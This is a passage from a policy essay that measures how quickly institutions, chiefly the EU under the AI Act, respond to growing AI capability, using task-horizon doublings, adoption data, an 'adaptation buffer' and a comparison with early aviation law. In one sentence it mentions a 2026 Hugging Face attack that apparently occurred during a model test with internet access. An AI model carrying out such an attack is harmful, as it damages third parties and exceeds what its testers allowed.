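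The measured delay also depends on which stage of a response is counted. EU negotiators reached political agreement on the AI Act 374 days after ChatGPT's launch, or 2.9 doublings at the 131-day rate. The AI Office made its first formal request for information after 10.4 doublings. By December 2026, more than 11 doublings after the launch, the Commission hadn't announced a fine against any AI developer under the Act. Any first fine would therefore come at least eight doublings after the political agreement.

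The first table also makes later responses look slower because it counts them all from ChatGPT's release, so it can't show whether institutions are falling further behind. To measure that, each response needs its own starting date. The EU took 39 months to take the AI Act from first proposal to law in force, or 5.7 doublings at the 207-day rate. It took eight months to do the same for the Omnibus, or 2.3 doublings at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months. By this measure, the EU's lag shrank even though AI was improving faster. But amending a law is easier than writing one, and some of the Omnibus's changes postponed duties.

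Postponed duties can fall further behind capability before they take effect. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend to project that the task horizon would pass one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If the horizon was about 40 hours in September 2026 and kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would pass that mark in spring 2027, before the EU's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems start in December 2027.

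Requiring more reliable work delays these dates. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons grew at almost the same rate as 50% horizons but were four to six times shorter. At the 131-day rate, models reach a given task length at 80% reliability about nine to 11 months after they reach it at 50%. Horizons still double as many times during a law's delay, but lawmakers have most of a year longer to prepare a law aimed at reliable systems.

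A different kind of measure can make the growth almost disappear. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) explains that the task horizon is closely tied to a model's error rate on single steps. Suppose a task has $n$ independent steps and the model gets each one wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. The model completes the whole task with probability $q$ when

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n = q, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \approx \frac{\ln(1/q)}{\varepsilon}.$$

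Halving a model's error rate per step doubles the length of task it can complete. With an error rate of 5%, a model has an even chance of finishing a task of about 14 steps. If the error rate falls by a factor of 61, to about 0.08%, that length rises to about 850 steps, though the success rate on each step has risen by less than five percentage points, from 95% to 99.92%.

The relevant description depends on the harm. If a single answer is enough to do damage, the model has become only slightly more capable of it. For a harm that takes 850 correct steps in a row, such as a long attack on a company's network, the chance of success has risen from practically zero to one half. The formula ignores real agents' ability to notice and correct mistakes. Kwa and colleagues found that repeating a failed action accounted for 12 of 31 sampled failures by a version of GPT-4 but only two of 32 by o1, although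 o1's failures were on harder tasks.

### Whether risk follows adoption

Every figure so far measures what models can do. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this is the wrong measure for judging how quickly institutions respond. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) distinguishes the invention of AI methods from innovation, which turns the methods into products. People and firms then have to adopt the products. Diffusion, the wider spread of a technology through society, may also require firms to reorganise and laws or social norms to change.

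Each stage takes time, and a better model can't remove most of the delays. One reason, which Cotra and Narayanan discuss in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, is that the developers of a self-driving car or a travel-booking agent need to learn from its failures in the real world, but few customers want to be test subjects. Institutions can delay a technology for much longer. American air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

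In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor restated their view that AI causes benefits and harms when people deploy it, not when a company develops it. They argue that governments should therefore worry less about the speed of development and concentrate on deployment. They expect slow effects even if models keep improving rapidly, so a 175-fold rise in task horizons would not count against their view. If they are right, an institution has until a technology is in wide use to respond, and that may be years after the first impressive test result.

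#### How many people and firms use AI

AI adoption looks fast or slow depending on what is measured. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of AI statistics, reports that generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. The United States was well behind, at 28.3%. About 88% of organisations used AI in some form, but in nearly every business function fewer than 10% used AI agents.

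Even regular users may not use AI much. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology* like the essay, give an earlier estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Stanford's later figure is lower, at 28.3%, so the two figures probably measure different things.

The share of US firms that report using AI depends heavily on how the question is worded. In its business survey, the US Census Bureau used to ask whether a firm had used AI to produce goods or services, and by autumn 2025 about 10% said yes. When it asked instead about AI in any business function, the share jumped to about 18%. A bakery whose owner writes advertisements with a chatbot could now answer yes without having changed how it uses AI. Joining the two series would therefore show a surge in adoption that didn't happen. Both shares are far below Stanford's 88%,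 probably in part because the Census survey includes so many small firms.

Whether the EU acted late therefore depends on how adoption is measured. It was late by the number of people who have tried a chatbot, since mass use began well before the Commission could enforce its rules. But most of the exposure was still to come if adoption is measured by working hours or the use of agents.

For some rules, the harm from delay clearly depends more on how widely AI is used than on how capable it is. Recruitment software can treat applicants unfairly only if employers use it, so the harm to applicants from postponing the EU's high-risk duties depends on how many employers buy such software before December 2027. A doubling of the task horizon by then may make little difference to them.

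#### Upgrades can skip the slow stages

Narayanan and Kapoor give an example of slow adoption that also reveals a weakness in their argument. Nearly a year after companies introduced reasoning models, hardly anyone was using them. Use rose dramatically when OpenAI changed the default by releasing GPT-5, which chose automatically when to reason at length.

People and firms can take years to start using AI, but replacing the model inside a product they already use takes very little time. Liu makes a similar point about robots, which are slow to buy, certify and install but can then gain new abilities through a software update faster than regulators can adjust. Half the population already uses generative AI, so slow adoption protects institutions much less than it did in 2022.

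#### Risks that need few users or none

Some harms don't depend on wide adoption. One criminal with a capable model can attack a hospital even if hospitals, banks and government offices haven't learned to use AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. They apply their argument about slow diffusion to jobs and the economy, and for misuse they argue separately that society can strengthen its defences.

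The incidents of 2026 are harder to fit into their framework because the Hugging Face attack happened during a test, before any customer was involved. Counting a test with internet access as deployment would preserve the claim that risks arise at deployment, but deployment could then begin months before a release, and slow adoption would no longer provide the time it was supposed to.

Kapoor and Narayanan propose responding to misuse with resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They compare AI with earlier programs that search software for flaws. These programs have been far better than people at finding flaws for years, and anyone can download them. Governments didn't ban them, and defenders used them too, with better access to their own systems than attackers had. For biological weapons, Kapoor and Narayanan want stronger screening of orders for synthetic DNA and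 closer tracking of dangerous materials, since an attacker needs more than information. These measures also help against attackers who don't use AI.

Kapoor and Narayanan prefer this to restricting AI models, which they think would burden legitimate users and need ever stricter controls as the technology spread. But they don't expect an easy transition. When computer viruses first spread over the internet, 15-year-olds could take down major websites, and they think AI may again upset the balance between attackers and defenders. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at particular risk.

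This is a good guide to which measures to choose, but it doesn't show that institutions have enough time. Resilience requires legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate and thousands of organisations to repair their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves call the record of government action on resilience underwhelming. They blame the American government's many veto points, much as Marchant and colleagues blamed slow institutions for the pacing problem 15 years earlier. Slow adoption gives no extra time to prepare for risks that a few users are enough to create, and strengthening hospitals may take longer than passing a law about models.

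### The adaptation buffer

Institutions get some time before a dangerous ability reaches everyone, because the first model to have it usually belongs to one company that controls access. The ability spreads much further once an open-weight model has it, because anyone can download the model, run it and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take it back. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the best models by about four months. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly say that publicly available capabilities trail the frontier by "at most a few months".

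Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide spread. During this time, society can watch what the most advanced models do and prepare for everyone to have the same ability. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. If open-weight models took the average four months to match it, defenders had until early August, about when the Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models.

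A four-month buffer is slightly shorter than one doubling at the 131-day rate. The UK institute's results on Mythos Preview came out well within four months, but changing the EU's compute threshold could take six months, and the Omnibus took eight. No law in the first table went from proposal to application within four months, although the government suspended Anthropic's models well within that time by using an existing law.

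The four-month figure is an average based on general capability, so it may be wrong for a particular danger. An open-weight model could match a closed one on most tests and still be worse at hacking. Running a large model also requires expensive hardware, which keeps some attackers out for longer. But the buffer shrinks if the first company with a new ability sells it to everyone right away, because an attacker can then try to get around the safeguards without waiting for an open-weight copy.

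Companies and governments can make the buffer more useful by giving defenders early access to models so they can find and repair flaws, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Kapoor and Narayanan, who oppose most restrictions on models, accept that testing before release could give defenders more time if governments did it well.

Institutions can also prepare before the buffer begins. A laboratory that already screens orders for synthetic DNA doesn't need to react within four months of a model becoming more capable in biology. The short buffer is mainly a problem for defences that depend on knowing exactly what the new model can do, such as fixing the particular software flaws it can find.

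### A comparison with aircraft

American aviation has well-documented dates and a measure of progress, flight duration, that resembles the task horizon. The Wright brothers' longest flight on 17 December 1903 lasted 59 seconds. In May 1923, two army pilots flew non-stop across the United States in just under 27 hours. Flight duration had grown about 1,600-fold in less than 20 years, which is 10.7 doublings, or one every 22 months.

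Congress passed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926, which was 8,190 days after the Wrights' first flight. It was the first federal law to require licences for pilots and safety certificates for aircraft. The government issued its first pilot's licence the following April.

| | Federal aviation law | EU duties for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Starting event | First powered flight, 1903 | ChatGPT, 2022 |
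| Days until the law | 8,190 (adopted) | 610 (in force), 976 (applied) |
| Doublings over that time | at least 10.7, in flight duration | 4.7 and 7.5, in task horizon |
| Use of the technology at the time | Fewer than 6,000 airline passengers a year | About half the population within three years |

The EU responded far faster than Congress in calendar time, and also faster, though by a smaller margin, in doublings of capability. By the time the EU made its first formal request for information, 10.4 doublings had passed. These figures depend heavily on the measure chosen. Aircraft speed, for example, rose only about ninefold between 1903 and the mid-1920s, which is just over three doublings.

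The last row supports Narayanan and Kapoor's approach. Congress acted more than two decades after the invention, but this was early for passengers' safety because no more than a few thousand Americans a year travelled by airline at the time. The EU acted sooner after the starting event but much later in the spread of the technology. Waiting was also safer with aircraft than with AI because people could not download copies of the newest aeroplane, and even a serious crash usually harmed only those on board or on the ground nearby.

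### Stanford's claim that the gap widened

The most widely quoted judgment on whether responses have kept pace with capability comes from Stanford's AI Index, whose co-chairs write that AI is "scaling faster than the systems around it can adapt". Stanford's summary, quoted in Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, describes "a widening gap between what AI can do and how prepared we are". Testing whether the gap is widening would require measuring it on at least two dates.

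The index has many measures of capability and of the safety and governance response, but it does not measure the lag between them. It reports that models rose from 60% to nearly 100% of the human level on a leading coding benchmark in a year. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), the chapter with most of the evidence on safety, has several indicators of the response.

| Indicator | Earlier | 2025 |
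|---|---|---|
| Incidents in the AI Incident Database | 233 (2024) | 362 |
| Average score on a transparency index for AI developers | 58 (2024) | 40 |
| Businesses without a responsible AI policy | 24% | 11% |
| Jobs dedicated to AI governance | – | up 17% |

The 55% rise in incidents is weak evidence that preparation got worse. More people used AI in 2025, so incidents could rise even if each use became safer. The database also depends on press reports and human editors, and favours English-language media and prominent cases. Meanwhile, more surveyed organisations than in 2024 said their responsible AI policies had reduced incidents. That is only their own impression, but the database can't be used to check it.

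Governance jobs and company policies both improved, which counts against the verdict. But a 17% rise in governance jobs and a jump in coding scores have no common unit for comparison, and a company can adopt a policy without changing how it uses AI. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) similarly treats national AI strategies as evidence of what governments intend, not of what they have achieved.

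The fall in transparency is the index's best evidence for a widening gap. If capability rises while developers disclose less about their training data, computing power and effects on users, outsiders fall behind in absolute terms, whatever the units. But the score had risen from 37 to 58 the year before, so a single fall doesn't establish a trend. Reporting on safety tests also remained patchy, although almost all leading developers published capability test results.

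Stanford's researchers say that gaps in measurement limit what they can conclude about responsible AI. They have good evidence that AI spread quickly and that developers became more secretive in 2025, but it doesn't show how many months or doublings institutions were behind in either year.
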